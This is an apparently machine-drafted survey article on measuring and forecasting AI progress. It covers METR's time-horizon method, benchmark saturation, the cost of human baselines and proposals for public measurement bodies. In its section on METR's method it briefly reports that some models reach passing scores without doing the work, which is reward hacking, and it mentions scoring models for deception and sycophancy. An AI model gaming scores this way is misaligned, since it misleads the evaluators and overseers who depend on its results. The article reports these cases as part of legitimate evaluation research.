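# Measuring, modelling and forecasting AI progress as a research field

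## What it means to measure, model and forecast AI progress

Researchers who study AI progress try to establish how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving, why, and what is likely to come next. Few people do this work in public. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, follows trends in machine learning and forecasts where they lead. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI track their own models, and governments have set up bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

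Far more people follow measurements of AI progress than produce them. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, Wall Street investors closely study a single METR chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off. METR had about 30 staff at the time. Whether work on this scale will grow into a substantial, resource-intensive field of research depends partly on what the work involves. It consists of three activities that people often confuse.

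### Three activities

Measuring means giving AI systems a test and recording a result that others can check. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when leading models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Neither result shows what caused it or when to expect the next one.

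Modelling means trying to explain such a trend by its inputs: computing power, better algorithms and the labour of researchers, some of which AI systems now supply. Also in November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, predict text they have not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to those figures. The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. The lines don't explain why the fall sped up. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used to build it, imply that it should have slowed down. A modeller therefore has to decide how much of the change came from extra hardware, a better training method or AI systems doing research, because progress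 after a one-off jump in spending would look very different from progress driven by a self-reinforcing loop of AI-led research.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, but this does not mean they do eight times as much research. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used standard economic assumptions to infer that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Unlike the measured increase in code, this estimate depends on those assumptions.

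A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, and their post shows how measuring, modelling and forecasting inform one another. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-fold AI R&D acceleration, meaning the increase in the speed of AI progress from AI doing part of the research.

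They then used several models to date the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Their most elaborate model, fitted to the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027, while a simple extrapolation of self-reported gains in labour productivity gave mid-2028. Within one post, they reached dates more than a year apart by changing the method and the data. METR's own estimate was also uncertain (METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate), and that uncertainty carries over to every date based on it.

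Even researchers who measure AI progress well can disagree about forecasts. In April 2026, a Times reporter asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would begin that year. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%, The Star reported. Forecasts can vary even more with how the event is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

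### The basic quantities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. It is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but in a progress report the next month METR (2026) called the larger set nearly saturated too. By May, METR had warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

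An AI model's score is easier to interpret next to a human baseline, which is the recorded time or score of skilled people on the same tasks. The baseliners in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR pays them to finish each task as fast as they can. They start out unfamiliar with the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so someone who already knew it would probably need less time. Baselines are scarce for the longest tasks, where they are most useful for assessing the newest models. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take a person eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

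A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can run unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon describes average success across tasks of about that length, so the chance of success on a particular task may be far from even. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mainly technical ones with clear success criteria, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

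Other quantities describe what goes into a model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Because algorithms improve, the same number of operations achieves more each year. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. If a new method is four times as efficient as the old one, a model trained with 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25. This lets forecasters put progress in hardware and algorithms on one scale. Epoch AI, for instance, has estimated an upper bound on the effective compute needed to train a model to emulate human reasoning.

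Pretraining loss is measured partway between the inputs and the finished product. A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, then goes through further stages that teach it to write code, solve problems or follow instructions. The loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text at the end of the first stage. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. The OpenAI figures above come from that post. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered with his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the later stages of training, so two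 models with equal loss may differ a good deal in what they can do for a user.

Both men want measures that could support pacing as well as research. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. For example, companies could agree not to cross certain thresholds until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A measure used to set such a limit has to be much more robust than one used in a research paper.

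Kaplan compared loss with a capability index, which is a single number for each model, estimated statistically from the model's scores on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Much of the appeal of such an index is that it still works when any one of its benchmarks saturates.

### From a list of records to full-time organisations

For decades, forecasting AI mostly meant asking people. In 1973, the British researcher Donald Michie published a survey he had taken after a lecture. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) counted twelve major surveys from 2006 to the time they wrote. They judged most earlier forecasting attempts rather ineffective, with one exception. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a line through the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program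 would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They could do this because chess had a widely accepted rating system, which other areas of AI lacked.

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, tried to collect the existing measurements of AI progress because, it said, there was no good single place to find the best results on well-specified tests. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) merged lists that other people had kept separately, including image-recognition scores, speech-recognition errors and chess ratings, into one public notebook. The notebook was organised into problems, metrics for each problem, and individual measurements. One metric, marked as unsolved, required a single system to solve every other solved problem in the notebook, which gives an idea of how narrow the systems of 2017 were. The project,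 supported by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was active only that year, and the notebook now carries a notice that it is out of date.

Stanford's AI Index also began in 2017, and it has lasted. Its founder, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, complained that for lack of data "we are flying blind in our discussions about artificial intelligence". Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* compared the new index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500. It had at least 18 measures, and many of them counted activity: papers, course enrolments, job openings, and start-ups, whose number had grown 14-fold since 2000. Activity can grow without the technology improving, so the index also compared machines with people at tasks such as speech recognition and question answering. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao were among its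 funders, so companies have been paying for systematic measurement of AI since it began.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues then asked what a research programme on forecasting would look like. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and respond again. They invited 32 people, and 15 took part. The opening question was whether forecasting AI progress is, or could be, a well-defined research topic. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated the proposed questions and methods for importance and feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The top priorities included checking past forecasts, making forecasts useful for decisions, and judging the quality of performance measures. The experts thought statistical methods were more promising than expert judgment, but they saw value in combining the two.

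A dozen raters cannot represent a discipline, but the discipline barely existed at that point. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that "little work has been conducted" on the subject, called the field nascent and believed theirs to be its first research agenda. They also noted that few broad studies of AI forecasting had appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the leading journal for technology forecasting, which published their paper in September 2021.

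Full-time organisations soon followed. Epoch AI started in April 2022 with a founding team of seven, to study trends in machine learning and improve forecasts of transformative AI. Within the year it had 13 people, equivalent to nine full-time posts, and a grant from Open Philanthropy, which had also funded the EFF list. METR began as ARC Evals, inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. Private philanthropy supplies most of its money. AI companies give it computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help with testing their models.

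### The prediction and how to check it

The prediction that this work will become a large field developed across several documents, and no one person clearly originated it. Sarma and colleagues come close to making the full prediction in a text that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked. They describe forecasting infrastructure as immature and ask public and philanthropic funders to scale up the kind of evaluation that METR, Epoch AI and the British and American institutes carry out. They also want AI companies to monitor how far AI is automating their own research. But they are recommending this growth rather than predicting it, and a field that deserves funding may go without it for a long time.

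As a prediction, it consists of four claims. None of them has a deadline, and without one they could never be proved wrong. The end of 2030 is a reasonable deadline because it gives institutions time to grow but is soon enough for the answer to matter.

| Claim | Success by the end of 2030 | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The field will grow large | Thousands of people work in it full time, with their own journals and training routes | The leading organisations still count their staff in tens |
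| It will be costly | A credible measurement of a leading model takes a budget that only large institutions can find | AI systems write, run and score the tests so cheaply that a small team can keep up |
| Companies, nonprofits and public bodies will all take part | Each of the three runs its own measurements and publishes results on which the others rely | One of them produces nearly all the data, and the others comment on it |
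| It will need shared infrastructure | Rival organisations use common confidential tests, human baselines and secure routes of access to models | Each organisation keeps its own tests, and nobody can compare the results |

If AI systems take over the work of evaluation, the field could matter a great deal while employing few people and costing little. They have not done so yet. In November 2026, METR tested whether models could design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving quickly, so this result may not hold for long, and anyone who expects the field's costs to rise has reason to watch for a change.

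A weak version of the claim about participation is already true, since companies, nonprofits and public institutes all test models today. The criterion in the table is therefore stricter than mere presence, because a public institute that can only read what a company chooses to send it participates in name only.

Shared infrastructure is the hardest of the four to judge, because a field may need something that nobody builds. OpenAI, for example, measured its loss figures on text from its own codebase. Its models were unlikely to have seen this text in training, but another developer could not repeat the measurement without access to the code. To compare developers by perplexity, as Pachocki proposes, someone would have to assemble a common text that all of them can use and none of them has trained on, guard it, and replace it when it leaks.

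People who follow the field hold four broad views about which of these claims will prove right. Some expect measuring AI progress to become a large and costly science, because stronger models call for longer tasks, more human baselines and more elaborate experiments. Others argue that public institutions should do the measuring, since governments will act on the results and, as Sarma and colleagues put it, forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A third view is that AI developers will do most of it, because only they can see things like how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power, both of which appear in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Sceptics think the measures are too weak to support a forecasting science. The newsletter Understanding AI has objected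 that they favour tidy, checkable tasks over the work people actually do. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the same competitive pressures shape both the tests and the models.

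## The case that measuring AI progress will become a large and costly science

People who expect the field to become large and costly argue that governments, companies and investors need to measure AI capabilities because their decisions depend on them. As models improve, existing tests become too easy to measure them, and harder tests take more skilled labour, computing power and research. They conclude that anyone who wants to keep measuring must spend more.

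Good evidence supports the first two steps. The third is easier to dispute, because a test can be harder for an AI system without being more expensive to make. The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that somebody will pay for these tests rather than do without them. METR's work is the best case for examining this argument, because METR publishes its methods and difficulties in detail and has had to add harder tasks twice since March 2025.

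### Why decisions depend on measurement

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the AI research nonprofit Transluce, argued in 2026 that measurement makes governance possible, and he took much of his evidence from other fields. Oil and gas operations leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. Once satellites could trace a leak to a particular site, operators began to repair major leaks within days of detection, and the European Union later required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. He also cited fuel-economy standards for cars, which regulators could set because they had the chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates road resistance and gives the same reading each time.

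In these cases, measurement gave polluters a reason to change and regulators something to enforce. Steinhardt expects it to do the same for AI. He suggests public scores for faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so that companies would compete on them as carmakers compete on fuel economy. He also points out that the EU's AI Act and California's law SB 53 already call for developers of advanced models to evaluate them. Without tests that others can repeat, each developer largely decides how to measure its own systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such rules would bind, has endorsed the argument.

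Steinhardt partly concedes a weakness in the comparison with methane. Climate scientists knew what to measure because they understood how emissions cause warming, whereas nobody has an equally clear account of which AI measurements predict harm. A second difference affects cost. Methane stays the same from year to year, so a good infrared camera remains useful for as long as it works, but AI tests saturate, so whoever measures AI has to keep buying new ones.

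Decisions already depend on existing measurements of AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* notes that many leading developers have committed to using measurements of particular capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's time-horizon chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. The Star reported that chief executives had radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. It added that the chart does not measure this, since its tasks cover only programming and AI research. If executives are using a chart about software to answer questions about staffing, there is demand for measurements that nobody yet supplies. That demand is a reason to expect the field to grow, though it does not guarantee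 funding.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that vary widely in length. The 2025 paper used 170. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 ranged from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster. A computer scores every task.

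Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Under this rule, evaluators can't make long tests cheaply by stringing short ones together.

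Next, METR measures how long each task takes a person. Its baseliners get the same instructions and generally the same tools as the AI system, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives one slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.) For the 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the tasks that ranged from a minute to 30 hours, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

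METR then combines the model with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and adjusts this combination on a small separate group of tasks. It runs the resulting system six independent times on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. This could in theory be done in a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks turn out to need repair, and some models find ways to get a passing score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check them and settle the scores.

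The next step turns those successes and failures into a single number. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

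where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of b. So the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

In METR's 2025 results, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies that b is about 0.86. On a curve with that slope, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its 50-minute horizon, would succeed on about 88% of five-minute tasks, 35% of 100-minute tasks and 13% of eight-hour tasks. The model therefore sometimes completes tasks far longer than its horizon and sometimes fails at much shorter ones.

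METR uses a 50% success rate for its time horizons partly because higher rates are expensive to measure. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails about once in 100 tasks, so a test of 50 tasks could hardly distinguish it from one that succeeds 97% of the time. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Yet someone who wants to hand important work to an AI system would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one. METR has only indirect evidence about how the 99% horizon has grown. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects that the 99% horizon has too.

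Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Across 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace in 2024. When METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger task set in January 2026, it again got a long-run doubling time of 196 days. The horizons of individual models are less certain. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% for recent models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal ratios of human time represent equal increases in difficulty for an AI system.

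### How quickly the tasks ran out

METR wrote in February 2026 that most of the tasks that determined its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Those tasks were more than long enough to measure a model with a horizon of 50 minutes. But by late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached four hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein was asked to explain in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The enlarged set of January 2026 had about 230 tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours.

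The task set was soon too small. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task in the set. A model that succeeds on most of the longest tasks could have a horizon slightly or far above them, and the data can't show which. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

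METR responded on November 20, 2026, with a harder set of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people much longer, along with more open-ended work. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a similar pace. The horizon rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours in the 20 months after the first paper appeared, which is about five doublings, or one every four months, though the two figures come from different tasks. At eight hours a day, 27 hours is about three and a half working days, though press accounts such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) described it as about a working week.

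Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. To test work that calls for judgment, METR asked models to design evaluations and grade philosophical arguments. Models graded the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America, which drew on MIT Technology Review. They were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but remained behind people.

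A plausible reason for the gap is the way developers train models. They rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer immediately. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said that much more work was needed.

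The November results create two kinds of extra work for evaluators. Models are so capable on checkable tasks that only very long tests still challenge them. For tasks that call for judgment, shorter tests may still be hard enough, but skilled people have to score them because no computer can do it reliably.

### What longer tasks would cost

The cost of human baselines is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task, the hours per attempt and the hourly pay. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks as long as the current horizon, which is 27 hours according to METR, and has three people attempt each one at $100 an hour. The number of tasks, the number of attempts and the pay are assumptions chosen for illustration. The 150 attempts would take 4,050 hours and cost $405,000. At the same assumed pay, the 2,529 hours behind the 2025 paper would have cost about $253,000, for more than three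 times as many tasks.

Now suppose that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the evaluator keeps the tasks as long as the horizon. After a year, the tasks would be about ten times as long. Each attempt would take about 272 hours, and the same design would cost about $4.1 million. This cost depends heavily on the assumptions, as shown in the table, where each row changes only one of them.

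| Change to the example | Cost at 27 hours | Cost one year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | $405,000 | $4.1 million |
| The horizon doubles every seven months, as in 2019–2025 | $405,000 | $1.3 million |
| The evaluator wants three successful attempts per task, and people succeed as often as in the 2025 paper | $790,000 | $8.0 million |
| One attempt per task instead of three | $135,000 | $1.4 million |
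| People attempt only eight of the 50 tasks, and experts estimate the rest | $65,000 | $650,000 |

The third row may be too high, because people who fail sometimes give up early. The last row is closest to what METR did with its longest tasks in January 2026, when it had timed people on only about a sixth of them. That row leaves out the cost of the experts' estimates. It shows that an evaluator can save most of the money by accepting less certain figures.

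Evaluators can also spread the cost of baselines by using the same human times for every model they test. If an evaluator tested 14 models on the test in the first row before it saturated, the human baselines would cost about $29,000 per model. But faster AI progress reduces how long a task set stays useful and raises the price of the next one.

Tenfold growth can't continue for long, because the method would break down. After about 16 months at the current pace, a task at the horizon would take a person some 600 hours, or 3.6 months of full-time work. By the time someone had finished it, the horizon would have doubled again. Extra money would not solve this. Splitting the task among ten people would not show how long it takes one person, and a coherent task doesn't divide neatly anyway. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast of anyone's budget for 2028. It is better evidence that evaluators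 will soon have to replace timed baselines, and that they will have to do research to find an alternative.

Other costs would rise too. Six runs on each of 50 tasks make 300 runs per model, and an agent generally needs more computing power for a longer task. METR also has to check that each model had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text that models process, since a model that runs out may look less capable than it is. Human reviewers checking for cheating also have longer records to read.

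When scoring is automatic, people do most of their work once, when they build and time the task, but tasks that call for judgment also need people to grade the results of every new model tested. If an expert spent one hour on each of the 300 results, at the same assumed $100 an hour, grading would cost $30,000 per model. For 14 models, the total would be $420,000, slightly more than the baselines cost in the main example. An hour may be too little to judge the result of several days' work.

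The work also requires people who are hard to find even with enough money. Steinhardt writes that METR often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations, and that the field lacks people who combine technical skill with a sense of what governments need. The first time-horizon paper had 25 authors. The spread of AI has also made it harder to study people. In February 2026 METR announced that it was redesigning its second experiment on developers' productivity because wider use of AI had caused selection effects, so the people and work in the study no longer represented developers in general. If skilled programmers grow reluctant to work without AI, evaluators may find it harder to obtain unaided human baselines for tasks of any length.

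### Whether measurement could become cheaper

All of these estimates assume that people will keep doing the expensive work. AI systems might instead write the tests, supply the reference times and grade the answers. METR already uses language models to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, though people make the final decision.

Steinhardt argues for measurement, but he also argues for making evaluation cheap enough to become routine, and Transluce is building a tool called Docent to speed up the analysis of complex agents' behaviour. He compares evaluation with solar power, where costs fell as production grew until clean energy could compete without special support. If he is right, each evaluation will cost less, but total spending could still rise, as it did in solar power, because people buy more of something when it is cheap. Lower prices therefore weaken the claim that only large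 institutions will be able to afford credible measurement much more than they weaken the claim that the field will be large.

Some long tasks are already cheaper to make than the calculation implies. In April 2026 METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild existing software. Agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line program. Evaluators don't need to devise a solution to such tasks, because the original program shows how the copy should behave. They could also find even longer tasks of this kind, since so much software exists. But they would still need to estimate how long the work takes people, and success would show only that a model can reproduce a known design, not that it can decide what to build.

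In November, METR tested the broader possibility directly by asking models to do an evaluator's creative work. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful, while another summary used the milder phrase "borderline-useful". A borderline design might need only a few hours of correction, but on either account METR could not yet leave test design to a model.

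For now, this result supports the expectation that costs will rise, and it suggests where automation will help first. Models are good at tasks with checkable answers, so they will probably become useful for writing, repairing and scoring such tasks. But the models under test already do best on these tasks, and evaluators have the least left to learn from them. Grading open-ended work takes the kind of judgment that models lacked when they graded philosophical arguments. Before using models to grade such work, an evaluator would need people to check how far the grades could be trusted.

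An AI system that designed evaluations METR wanted to use would make measurement cheaper, and it would also be doing a valuable part of AI research. Governments and companies would then have more reason to want good measurements. With cheaper measurement, a small staff might meet much of that demand without a large field.

Better statistics can also reduce costs by letting evaluators use far fewer questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, places test-takers and questions on one scale, so an evaluator who knows roughly how capable an AI model is can choose questions near its level. Very easy and very hard questions reveal little because almost everyone gets the same result. In a simple logistic model, the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so a question with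 a 50% chance of success gives about as much information as five with a 95% chance.

This saving is real but happens only once. In the cost formula, better statistics reduce the number of tasks or attempts, while AI progress keeps increasing the hours per attempt. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a method that cut costs to a tenth would be offset within about a year. The most informative tasks for a strong model are also those near its horizon, which are long and expensive. Evaluators also cannot safely infer the difficulty of longer tasks from existing data. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, whereas difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Evaluators have to collect data on longer tasks to learn whether difficulty levels off again among them.

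How much an evaluator needs to spend on precise human baselines depends on the question. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with allowance for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. An error that changes all the human times by the same factor shifts every horizon by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. A forecaster estimating the rate of progress can therefore probably use rough baselines, but a regulator restricting models above a particular horizon needs more precise ones, because a 28–47% error could put a model on the wrong side of the limit.

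Existing test scores lead to much the same conclusion. Other organisations have already paid to create many benchmarks, and an analyst can cheaply convert the results into time horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this for fields including self-driving and computer use, using a method designed for less detailed data, and found similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. METR warned that much of the data was less robust than its own. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the idea to WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and found a doubling time of 4.8 months. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate.

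The two estimates of how long a task Opus 4.6 can do are 12 hours and 38 hours. Both could be right, because they come from different sets of tasks, but reused scores alone won't explain the difference. Reused scores also depend on somebody continuing to make benchmarks that the best models can't yet pass. METR keeps about 85% of its January 2026 task set private, mainly to stop models from training on the answers, so others can reuse its published scores but can't inspect or run most of the tasks. That makes it more likely that groups will duplicate each other's work.

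The remaining way to save money is to measure less. METR says that it has limited capacity, that it may skip some releases and that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. An evaluator under pressure can also accept wider margins of error or rely on estimated human times, as METR has done, or avoid tasks that need expert graders. So a rising price of measurement does not guarantee rising spending. Spending will rise only if the people who use the measurements consider the gaps serious enough to pay for better ones. A government would, for example, if it had written a capability threshold into law and could not tell which models had crossed it.

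## The case that public institutions should do the measuring

A government that needs to know which models have crossed a legal threshold can rely on the developers' reports, ask an outside group such as METR, or do the measuring itself. Supporters of public measurement prefer the last option because they regard data on AI progress as a public good, like official statistics. They also argue that a state can force companies to disclose information, and that a public body with a legal mandate does not depend on grants. The idea is older than METR's time-horizon chart, and an early, detailed proposal was much more modest than what supporters want now.

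### The 2021 proposal

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build permanent systems to measure what AI can do and how it affects society. They argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information. Officials learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard, so face recognition and deepfakes surprised them, even though researchers had worked on such technologies for well over a decade and had published papers and benchmark scores. Governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but they had nothing similar for AI.

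Clark had argued for common measures a year earlier, in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020). He imagined a car industry without horsepower as a standard unit, where one company advertises 100,000 "foxpower" and another 700,000 "flypower". He also warned that a single score can hide a fault, as when a face-recognition system works well overall but very badly for one group.

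Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal covered three kinds of monitoring. One was testing AI products already in use for harms such as bias. In 2018 the research project Gender Shades showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such testing to be continuous, because companies keep changing their products after an audit.

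Governments would also track research through paper counts, benchmark scores, and inputs such as data and computing power. A rising score on one benchmark can mislead, so Whittlestone and Clark suggested comparing related ones. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has harder variants that use unusually confusing photographs, or images of cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise on the original test but not on the variants, systems have improved at the test without becoming much more robust.

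The remaining kind of monitoring was to judge how mature AI is in fields that matter to a particular government. A health service might track medical diagnosis, and a security agency might track software that identifies people by their voices. Some of these fields lack good tests. Amazon held an annual contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves, but ended it, apparently because progress had disappointed the company. Robotics experiments are expensive and hard to compare between laboratories, so Whittlestone and Clark saw a role for public funding there.

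They listed six uses for the results. Regulators could check whether products still met the rules after each update. Published rankings would reward companies for fairer or more efficient systems. Impact assessments could use common measures, so that industry could not simply assess itself. Governments could compare their own AI research with other countries' and direct grants to fields with many papers but little progress. They would also get early warnings, for instance by tracking where developers were using very large amounts of computing power.

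Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the objectives and keep the core datasets and search tools, while universities and companies do some of the specialised work. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a decision that a department had to make. Otherwise, they warned, a government might create a measurement body that produced the wrong information for the wrong people.

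They also predicted that if governments did nothing, the private sector would fund measurements that served narrow commercial interests. Organisations outside government did take on the work, but the best-known measurements came from METR, which takes no cash from AI companies. The prediction may still come true for auditing, where companies are now choosing their own auditors.

### A standards agency and a map of research

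In April 2023, Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* proposed that an existing agency, NIST, do the measuring. It called for Congress to raise NIST's funding for AI programmes by $15 million over the 2023 level, including a $5 million increase that NIST had already requested. NIST had more than a century of experience in building measurement infrastructure. Its handwriting databases were the source of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that helped drive computer vision in the 1990s. But its AI funding had stagnated while AI development sped up, and researchers had no widely agreed way to assess the risks of general-purpose systems.

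Anthropic called more funding for NIST "shovel ready" and contrasted it with new regulators and a pause in AI development. The funding would burden a developer far less than either of those, so Anthropic's support for it is weak evidence that the company would welcome compulsory testing. Anthropic did accept the principle that someone independent should validate its systems.

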